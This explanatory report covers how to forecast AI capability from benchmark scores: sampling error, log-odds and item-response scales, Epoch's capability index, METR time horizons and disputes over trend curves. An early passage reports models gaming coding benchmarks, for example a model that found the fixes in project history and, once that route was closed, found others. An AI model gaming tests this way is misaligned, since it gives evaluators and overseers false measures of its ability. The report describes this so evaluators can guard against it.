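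Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, so it benefits when public ones look unreliable. But its own model did worst, which makes the result more believable. Some of the drop may occur because models without internet access can't read documentation, not because they can't look up answers. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions, since models looked for answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

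A large jump on one benchmark is a warning sign when scores on other benchmarks don't rise too. At Poolside, a company that trains coding models, one model's SWE-bench Pro score rose 20% over a weekend to about 64%. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) reports that the staff became suspicious because the model's other benchmark scores had not risen. The model had found the repairs in the project history. After the staff closed that route, they discovered that the model had others.

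Evaluators have started to guard against models looking up solutions. Epoch AI blocks network access on SWE-bench Verified and deletes all project history from after the bug report. Terminal-Bench requires a full record of every successful attempt on its 2.0 leaderboard and gives no credit for solutions found online. A forecaster should look for details of such safeguards before using a coding score, and be cautious if none are published.

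### Sampling error

Even a perfectly run test contains only some of the problems its authors could have written. Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 means 36 correct answers out of 41. With another 41 problems of the same difficulty, it might have solved 33 or 39. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

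Here *p* is the score, *n* is the number of problems, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 36/41 and *n* = 41, the middle of the interval is 84.6% and the margin is 10.1 points, so the interval runs from about 74% to 95%. The middle is below the score of 88% because a score near 100% can be too high by more than it can be too low.

Digital Applied gives a margin of 5.2 points for the same result. This matches one standard error, and a range of plus or minus one standard error covers the true value only about two times in three, so readers who take it for the full range will be overconfident. On the 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, a score of 87% has a 95% interval of about 83% to 90%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many problems.

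A second model that solved 34 of the 41 Tier 4 problems would score 83%, with an interval of 69% to 91%. The two intervals overlap almost entirely. Because both models took the same test, a fairer comparison counts only the problems that one solved and the other missed. In the best case for the leader, there are only two such problems and it solved both. If the models were equally good, the same model would solve both half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time. A lead of two problems, or five points, is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better.

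By the same test, a lead has to be at least six problems, or 15 points, before chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Six is enough only if the weaker model solved nothing that the stronger one missed; otherwise the lead has to be larger. Digital Applied says that Fable 5 "clearly leads" GPT-5.5 Pro on Tier 4, by 88% to 78%, but equally good models would produce that four-problem lead at least one time in eight.

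Short trends are even less certain than single scores. The Tier 4 record rose from six of 48 problems in October 2025 to 15 in January 2026, a gain of 19 percentage points. If the two results are independent, the 95% range for the true gain is about 3 to 35 points, or between one and twelve points a month. The real range is probably somewhat narrower because both results used the same problems, but a forecaster still couldn't infer much about the pace from them.

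Reporting only the best score among several models also biases the result upward. Suppose five models would each solve 80% of Tier 4 problems in the long run. If their results were independent, the best score on a set of 41 problems would average about 87%. With ten models, it would average nearly 90%. In practice the effect is smaller because the models attempt the same problems, but the record can still rise just because evaluators test more models.

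### Errors that bend the trend

Some errors do little harm to a forecast because they affect old and new models alike. If a weak scaffold lowers every model's score by five points, the trend line is five points too low but has the right slope. Faulty tasks that no model can pass distort the forecast more because they reduce scores proportionally. If 40% of a test's tasks are faulty in this way, true scores of 20%, 50% and 80% appear as 12%, 30% and 48%. The models are still ranked correctly, but the trend line rises too slowly and levels off at 60%. Dividing each score by 0.6 roughly corrects this.

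Changing a benchmark's rules causes a one-time jump in scores. When Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget tenfold, it reran several recent models under the new limit so forecasters could see how much the change had added to their scores.

Errors that grow with each model generation are the most dangerous because they look like progress. Newer models may have seen more published solutions in training, they often cost more to run, and some are better at finding answers online. Cursor tested three models at maximum effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and its results show how much finding answers online can affect scores.

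| Model | Usual set-up | History and internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

Over the three models, scores rose by 15 points in the usual set-up but only six in the restricted one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears. If the next model improved by the average of the last two gains, it would score almost 99% in the usual set-up but only 85% in the restricted one. The gap between the two scores didn't grow in the same way for OpenAI's models. It was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5, so a correction that suits one company's models would be wrong for another's. The choice of set-up can also change the ranking, since GPT-5.4 beat Opus 4.6 by almost three points in the usual set-up and lost to it by about one in the restricted one.

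## Choosing a scale for capability

Even when every score is sound, a forecaster has to decide what to plot. A straight line fitted to percentage scores eventually passes 100%, and its forecasts are usually misleading well before then.

### Percentages and log-odds

A gain of one percentage point means more near 100% than near 50%. On a 100-question test, a model that goes from 50% to 55% cuts its mistakes from 50 to 45, while one that goes from 90% to 95% halves them, from 10 to 5. Forecasters can allow for this by converting each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), also called the logit, as Gundlach and colleagues did. In log-odds, the first gain is 0.20 and the second is 0.75.

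Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. Equal steps in log-odds are worth fewer and fewer percentage points as the score approaches 100%:

| Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |

On SDBench, the stepwise diagnosis benchmark, GPT-4o scored 49.3% and o3 scored 78.6%. Another gain of 29.3 points would put a later model at 108%, which is impossible. In log-odds, the gain was 1.33, and repeating it would put the later model at 93%.

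FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 provide a rough test of both scales. The table shows the line through the records of November 2024 (at most 2%) and December 2025 (40%) extended to June 2026, once with the published scores and once with those scores divided by 0.57 to correct for faulty problems.

| | Straight line in percentages | Straight line in log-odds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as published | 58% | 77% | 87% |
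| Scores corrected for faulty problems | 101% | 94% | 87% |

The log-odds forecasts came closer both times, though one case with two data points is weak evidence. They are also very sensitive to scores near zero. If the best model at launch solved 1% of the problems instead of 2%, the log-odds forecast from the published scores rises from 77% to 82%, while the forecast in percentages stays at 58%.

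Small differences in score also produce large changes in log-odds near 100%. On the 41 private Tier 4 problems, one more correct answer adds about 0.1 to the log-odds in the middle of the range, but going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds. Forecasters should therefore give less weight to very high and very low scores. The log-odds also depend on the assumed minimum and maximum scores. If faulty tasks limit the maximum achievable score to 95%, a score of 90% is 18/19 of what is possible, which raises its log-odds from 2.20 to 2.89.

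### Item response theory

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't make different tests comparable. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro takes more skill than 80% on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks are harder. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tasks together. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as a family of mathematical models that connect people's answers to a trait that nobody can observe directly. The simplest version, the Rasch model, is:

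P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. An AI model with ability 1 has a 27% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 2. The chance is 50% at ability 2 and 73% at ability 3. Raising ability from 6 to 7 adds only about one percentage point, so the problem is useful mainly for comparing models with abilities near 2.

*A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in writing a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test measures precisely, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying their difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions near any one model's level, which makes the results noisier. Joining several benchmarks is one way to cover a wide range without writing an enormous test.

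### How Epoch AI joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to whole benchmarks. The formula comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model *m*, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4o's capability at 1.77 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of 33% for GPT-4o and 88% for GPT-5.

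They fitted the formula by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. The fit doesn't use release dates, so the roughly linear rise in capability over time comes from the scores.

The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling all of these values while halving the slopes. A temperature scale needs two fixed points for the same reason. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between values are meaningful.

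Researchers can estimate how hard tests are relative to each other from the scores of models that take several of them. Suppose model A scores 70% on an easy test and model B scores 30% on a hard one. These scores alone don't show which model is better. Model C takes both tests, scoring 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the difference in C's log-odds means the hard test is 3.6 units more difficult. That puts B 1.9 units above A, and B should score about 94% on the easy test. But this comparison depends entirely on C. If C's developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy test, the gap between the tests would look too large and B would seem better than it is. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and Epoch AI still requires at least four.

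Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat bottom part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. Predictions of scores on a new benchmark that use the index are therefore likely to be somewhat too low.

The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 to 16 points on the published index. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is less than five months of progress at that rate.

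A model's published value can change even if nobody retests it, because Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together. In the example above, suppose new results reduce the estimated gap between the two tests from 3.6 to 3.0. B's capability estimate then falls by 0.6, although its answers are the same. Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight, but it may also revise the fixed points, and it has changed the statistical method. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* lists better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the benefits of the new method. A forecaster should take all the values for a trend from the same release of the index, because values collected over several months may belong to different scales.

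The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead estimates four abilities for each test taker and adds human scores, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models. This is more realistic, but four abilities are harder to estimate than one, especially when most scores are missing.

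Converting an index value back into a benchmark score adds more error. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has 142.0 and scored 19%. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of those two scores to GPT-5's index value of 150 gives a score of about 75%. Yet the FrontierMath record in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out, was 38%. Two models are too few to show how a benchmark's scores rise with the index.

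### METR's time horizon

METR's scale uses hours of human work, which are much easier to interpret than index points. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks on which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

METR first needs tasks of known length. Its tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from about a second to 30 hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR finds its human experts mainly through its staff's professional contacts and requires them to pass a qualifying task. It pays them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for succeeding and for being fastest.

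The experts generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR has no valid times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

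Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, while *h* and β are the two numbers METR estimates for each model. For a task of length *h*, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate requires β(log *h* − log *t*) to equal log 4, which gives:

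80% horizon = *h* · (1/4)^(1/β)

In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (figures collected in *tdko's Shortform*, tdko 2025). With natural logarithms, β is ln 4 divided by ln(137/25), or about 0.81. The curve then predicts a 66% success rate on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. It also gives a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds, but that number is unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

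A model succeeds on about half of the tasks at its 50% horizon, but its chance of success varies from task to task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

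### What moves a model's horizon

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on easy tasks affect the horizon for hard ones. A model can therefore do strictly better and get a lower 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows this with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

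METR itself had made an error of this kind. Until March 2026 its calculation included a penalty on steep slopes, and correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Other choices are more a matter of judgement:

| Change in the analysis | 50% horizon of recent models | 80% horizon of recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
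| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | Often lower |
| Correcting for errors in human times | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | About 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |

The human times are noisy enough to need correcting. METR estimates that 80% of times from individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that appear longest, which makes the best models look better than they are.

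METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had so few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The 12-hour estimate could therefore be off by far more than an hour or two.

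### How the tasks change the trend

In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, so the total rose from 170 to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports what happened to the estimates:

| | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
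| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper without any change in the models. METR also changed its testing software, but this had little effect. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it has no strict rule for choosing them. Over two years, a doubling time of 109 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, and one of 89 days by about 300. Two forecasters who expect the trend since 2024 to continue can therefore differ by a factor of three because they used different versions of the same test.

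Errors in the human times matter much less to the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, kept the same tasks and allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for them. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

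That argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger experts worked on the harder tasks. If they did, METR's times for long tasks are too short compared with its times for short ones, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports. METR has a similar worry about its estimated times, because it had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

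Changing the definition of the horizon has a much larger effect. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human experts, who also fail more often as tasks get longer. On this definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is reasonable, but METR warns that its experts often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. The new horizon is also the point where the model's and the experts' reliability curves cross, and if their slopes are similar, a small change in either curve moves that point a long way.

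### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, going from 3 to 30 minutes of human time covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating the relationship from data. They used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models, and estimated each task's difficulty from how often the models solved it.

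They found that difficulty barely changes for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long and rises almost steadily with length outside that range, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On all 12 measures they used, their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's formula did. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

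METR's chart is still a good guide to how much models have improved relative to each other, even where the minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. But the steady relationship between time and difficulty might not continue beyond 30 hours, where METR's 228 tasks end. If difficulty rises slowly with task length after that, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models, and if it rises quickly, horizons could seem to stall.

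The ECI and METR's horizons mostly agree as well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. In their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

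Converting to hours makes a forecast easier to understand but also shows how uncertain it is. After three years, the ends of the 95% interval, 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, are 0.66 units apart. That is a factor of 11 in the time horizon, although the interval looks fairly narrow in units a year. Ho and colleagues therefore forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

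### Horizons in other fields

METR's headline figures apply to software and closely related work. When it used the same method in other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours on the original software tasks.

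Growth rates differed less between fields than horizons did. If the horizon for screen-based work also doubled every 131 days, a 40-fold to 100-fold gap would put it about 23 to 29 months behind software. A forecaster could use this lag as a first guess, but only by assuming that both fields keep the same pace.

The method works only where the time a task takes people predicts whether a model will succeed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found that this correlation was low for questions about videos. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although expensive jobs presumably take longer. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's curve to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Anyone who uses the method like this should first check that models fail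 more often on the problems that take people longer.

METR's latest update extends the comparison to work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for "AI research" would hide the difference between these tasks and the coding that goes with them.

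Human time is also a poor scale for medical diagnosis, because a specialist may recognize in a minute a disease that a generalist would never find. Doctors' scores on the same cases are a more natural reference point, but the choice of scale still matters. Between the two AMIE studies, the AI's lead over doctors in top-three accuracy barely changed in percentage points but fell from 1.04 to 0.63 in log-odds. With only 159 scenarios in the first study, chance could explain a drop of that size, so neither scale gives good evidence that doctors are catching up.

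## Choosing a curve and spotting a change of trend

Once the scores are on a suitable scale, the forecaster has to choose a curve to extrapolate them. Each common curve rests on an assumption about why AI improves, and more than one curve usually fits the scores so far.

### Four curves and their assumptions

Suppose the longest time horizon of any model rises from one hour to two in a year. A straight line adds another hour to reach three in the second year, while an exponential curve doubles again to reach four. A hyperbolic curve grows faster still. The simplest one through these points, 2/(2 − *t*) hours after *t* years, reaches four hours after 18 months and becomes infinite after two years. An S-shaped logistic curve could reach anything between two and four hours after two years, depending on where it levels off.

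| Curve | Pattern | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The same gain every year | Steady effort, with each year's work adding as much as the last |
| Exponential | The same percentage gain every year | Computing and research that grow by a steady percentage, with steady returns |
| Faster than exponential | A percentage gain that keeps rising | Feedback, such as AI doing more of the research that improves AI |
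| Logistic | Fast growth that slows and stops | A limit, such as a test's ceiling or a technique with little left to give |

Calling a trend "linear" or "exponential" is informative only if the scale is specified. A straight line on the ECI, or on a chart of the logarithm of the time horizon, corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon measured in hours. An exponential curve on the same chart would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Two forecasters who both expect "linear progress" can therefore make very different predictions if one means the time horizon in hours and the other means its logarithm.

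The scale also affects which curves make sense. A logistic curve is the natural choice for a percentage score, though its ceiling is uncertain. Time horizons have no maximum, so anyone who fits a logistic curve to them is claiming that AI progress itself will level off.

### Why early scores can't reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers:

score = *K* / (1 + *A*·e^(−*rt*))

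*K* is the ceiling, *A* sets the starting score and *r* sets how fast the score rises. The table compares a curve with *K* = 100, *A* = 49 and *r* = 0.725, a second curve with *K* = 50, *A* = 24 and *r* = 0.760, and a score that doubles at every step.

| Step | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 14% | 16% |
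| 4 | 27% | 23% | 32% |
| 5 | 43% | 33% | 64% |
| 6 | 61% | 40% | impossible |

A forecaster at step 2 can't tell the three curves apart, even with better statistics, because they all fit the data. Even step 4 helps little, because on a test with 100 problems the standard error of a score near 25% is about four points, as large as the gap between the two logistic curves. The gap becomes clear only around step 5, when the lower curve has already passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow.

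Information from outside the scores can settle the question much earlier. An audit of the problems in version 1 of FrontierMath revealed that faulty ones limited scores to roughly 60%, which no curve fitted to the first few scores could have shown.

### What a wrong growth rate costs

On a scale without a maximum, the growth rate matters most. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On the same tasks, the models released since 2024 gave a doubling time of 109 days, or 3.6 months. If the doubling time is *d* months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

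Over two years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 11 and the faster one by about 100. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about three working weeks at the slower rate and 30 at the faster one.

An error in today's horizon matters far less. If the true figure is six hours instead of 12, a forecaster with the right doubling time of 3.6 months will be wrong about every later date by only 3.6 months. This is why so much of the argument about METR's chart concerns its slope and shape.

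### The plateau dispute

METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve did. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. If the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling, as in the example above.

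In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* disputed this. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. By their fit, growth had already been slowing for eight months. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a firm forecast of their own, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

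Much of the disagreement comes from how the two sides fitted their curves. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes. A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models. For example, suppose a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by 10% and puts the first GPT-4 at twice its 5.4 minutes. The error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about ten times as large as the error for GPT-4 in squared minutes, but only about a fiftieth as large in squared logarithms.

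Those are also the models with the least certain horizons. METR's 95% interval runs from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4. Each upper limit is four or five times the lower one, so the errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which favors measuring them in logarithms. The logistic curve had much smaller errors in minutes than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues themselves say this comparison isn't fair, because METR never tried to minimize errors in minutes.

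Their second model says more about causes. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from training it to reason:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Each ability follows its own logistic curve. In the fit, the base model's inflection point falls in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and the inflection point for reasoning falls in June 2026. Multiplying logistic curves can produce a curve that looks exponential for years, because a new technique's curve starts to rise quickly as the old one's levels off. Ge and colleagues prove that with evenly spaced inflection points, the product grows exponentially before the first one, then ever more slowly, and flattens after the last. On this account, anyone who extends METR's line is assuming that breakthroughs as important as reasoning will keep arriving.

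### Checking the plateau against newer models

The simple logistic curve has performed badly. A logistic curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so a curve with its inflection point between them should level off at roughly three and a half hours. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a plateau. METR published it in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's data stopped one model earlier.

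Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was harder to reconcile with the curve. METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, on the newer set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the curve's plateau by the same percentage puts it at about five and a half hours, near the bottom of that interval.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes six months before Opus 4.6. From that starting point, a doubling time of seven months predicts 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and one of 3.6 months predicts 11 hours. The faster exponential came closer to the measured horizon, though the measurement's interval includes both predictions. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

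None of these models provides a test of the two-part version, whose forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards. The evidence since July is less direct but supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, mainly on verifiable tasks. That contradicts a mid-2026 plateau for coding and mathematics but not the idea of stacked S-curves, because Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no new breakthrough came along. That condition makes the idea hard to disprove, and forecasters can't get dates from it unless someone can predict breakthroughs.

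### Did growth speed up in 2024?

Other researchers think METR's original trend line rose too slowly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by fitting each to the early data, predicting the later scores, then adding one more AI model to the data and repeating the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is a fairer test than measuring how closely each curve fits known scores, because a flexible curve can fit noise in past data and then forecast badly.

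Three of the four measures showed a clear speed-up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index built from mathematics tests. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that bend steadily upwards forecast nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. The results held when it corrected for companies releasing models more often, which can make progress look faster.

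The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a coding test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best. Companies may not have trained their models for such restrictive conditions, or the test may have too little data to show a break, since its scores begin only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

Progress also seems to have sped up in METR's own figures. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223, and 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161. Part of the speed-up may come from the flat stretch in difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, so their horizons would have risen quickly then even if ability had grown steadily.

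But growth stayed fast beyond that range. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 3.7 months on average. So the uneven difficulty can explain some of the speed-up in 2024 but not the pace in 2025.

It is much less certain how far the speed-up extends beyond code and mathematics, and different kinds of work may need different curves. Epoch AI notes that all three accelerating measures rely heavily on verifiable tasks, which are the easiest to train on. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data on its own staff's work to argue that the horizon for real tasks at the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

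### How long a new technique can lift the trend

Reasoning models arrived within the same few months as several other changes, so Epoch AI couldn't separate their effects on the speed-up. Companies let models use more computing on each question and did much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

The distinction matters for forecasts because each cause has its own limits. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training budget, the company can do ten times as much of it by increasing the whole budget by only 9%. If it already takes half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. Gains from expanding a small item can therefore be very fast for a few years, but must then slow to the growth rate of the whole budget. The pseudonymous forum writer dprkay (2026) suspects in *dprkay's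 Shortform* that reinforcement learning's share is already too high to double again.

If that is right, the doubling time could drift back towards seven months, but growth would continue from the higher level reached during the speed-up. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months would leave horizons more than nine times as long as two years of doubling every seven months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

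Progress could instead speed up if AI systems help researchers build better ones, with each generation arriving sooner than the last. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers unreleased models. On that index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

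That interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method of analysis. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the company's later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

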